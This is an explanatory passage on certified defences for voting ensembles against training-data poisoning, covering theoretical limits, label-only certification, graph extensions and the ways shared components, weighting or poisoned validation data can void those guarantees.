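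In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022), Chen, Li and colleagues calculate the largest number of predictions that one set of poisoned examples can change at once. They also propose hash bagging, which replaces random sampling with a hash that limits how many members train on any one example.

### How much better the guarantees could get

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if even the most efficient learner needs m clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defence of this kind can tolerate more than about N/m poisoned examples in a training set of N, up to a constant factor. Voting among separately trained members already comes close to this limit, because dividing the data into N/m parts gives N/m competent members, and the attacker has to corrupt a fixed fraction of them. If the conjecture is true, large improvements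 will have to come from members that learn from fewer examples.

The certificate can be made more precise for a particular ensemble. Levine and Feizi's calculation assumes that one poisoned example is enough to change a member's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses knowledge of the members to drop this assumption when the attacker can change only labels. In the vote of 33 to 12, an attacker has to change at least 11 members' votes. If switching each member's vote took at least three changed labels, the decision would withstand 32 changed labels instead of 10.

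*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the voting method to graphs, such as networks of linked accounts, where the examples are not independent. The argument still works if the part that receives a link does not depend on other data the attacker might have changed. The method assigns each link to a part by hashing the features of the two accounts it joins, and assumes the attacker has not changed those features.

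### Shared components void the guarantee

The certificate is computed from the vote counts, assuming that a poisoned example can affect the decision through only one member. Anything that all the members share and that depends on the poisoned data breaks this assumption.

Sharing a feature extractor among the members recovers most of the accuracy lost by training them on separate data. In Levine and Feizi's version, one network learns features from all the training images without using their labels, and each member then trains a small classifier on these features, using only the labels in its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 1,000 members reached 89.0 percent accuracy, compared with 44.5 percent for fully separate members, and its predictions for half of the test images were certified to withstand 392 changed training labels. The certificate covers only attacks on labels,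 because an inserted or altered training image can change the features that all 1,000 members use.

A feature extractor trained on another dataset can be poisoned through that dataset. Jia and colleagues considerably improved their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by using a network already trained on ImageNet, and assumed that nobody had poisoned that network. If somebody had, the attack would affect every member without increasing the count of poisoned examples.

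Smaller leaks can also invalidate the proof. Levine and Feizi found that their starting code rescaled images using averages from the whole training set, even when a network trained on only a small part of it. One inserted image would then slightly change the input to every member. This might be harmless in practice, but it would invalidate the certificate, so they calculated the averages separately for each part. Choosing a spam filter's word list from the full email collection would create the same problem.

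An attacker can also influence the ensemble's decision by poisoning a learned combiner. If the combiner trains on the same data as the members, a few poisoned examples could lead it to give one member more weight than the other 49 together. The attacker would then need to change only that member's vote. A designer can avoid this by giving every member an equal vote or by learning the weights from data that the attacker cannot poison.

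Weighting the votes changes the calculation even when the weights are trustworthy. Suppose the winner leads by 21 in total weight, and its supporters include five members with a weight of 2, while all other members have a weight of 1. Switching those five votes to the runner-up cuts the lead by 20, and one more switched vote reverses the decision. The ensemble then withstands five poisoned examples, instead of the ten it would withstand with the same lead if every member had a weight of 1.

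A contaminated validation set can do as much damage. Suppose a designer tests every member on 100 held-out emails and keeps those that get at least 90 percent right. Many good members get 90 or 91 right. An attacker then adds two emails with false labels. If these members classify both emails correctly, both answers are marked wrong. Even a member with 91 correct answers now scores 91 out of 102, or 89.2 percent, so the designer drops all these members from the vote.

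### No protection against evasion

A poisoning certificate does not guarantee that the ensemble's answer is right, or that it will stay the same if an attacker changes the input. If a misspelling of "lottery" fools all 50 members of a spam filter, their unanimous vote to accept the email is wrong but still certified against at least 24 poisoned examples. Members trained on different data can still share a weakness, as they did in Smutz and Stavrou's SVM ensembles.

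The certificate can, however, cover attacks with hidden triggers. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that this protection assumes the trigger would not work without poisoned training data. Suppose an ensemble trained on clean data correctly recognises a stop sign with a small sticker on it, with a lead of 21 votes. Adding ten poisoned examples to the training data then cannot make it misread that sign. If the sticker fools the ensemble without any poisoning, the attack is evasion, and the designer also needs a defence against altered inputs.
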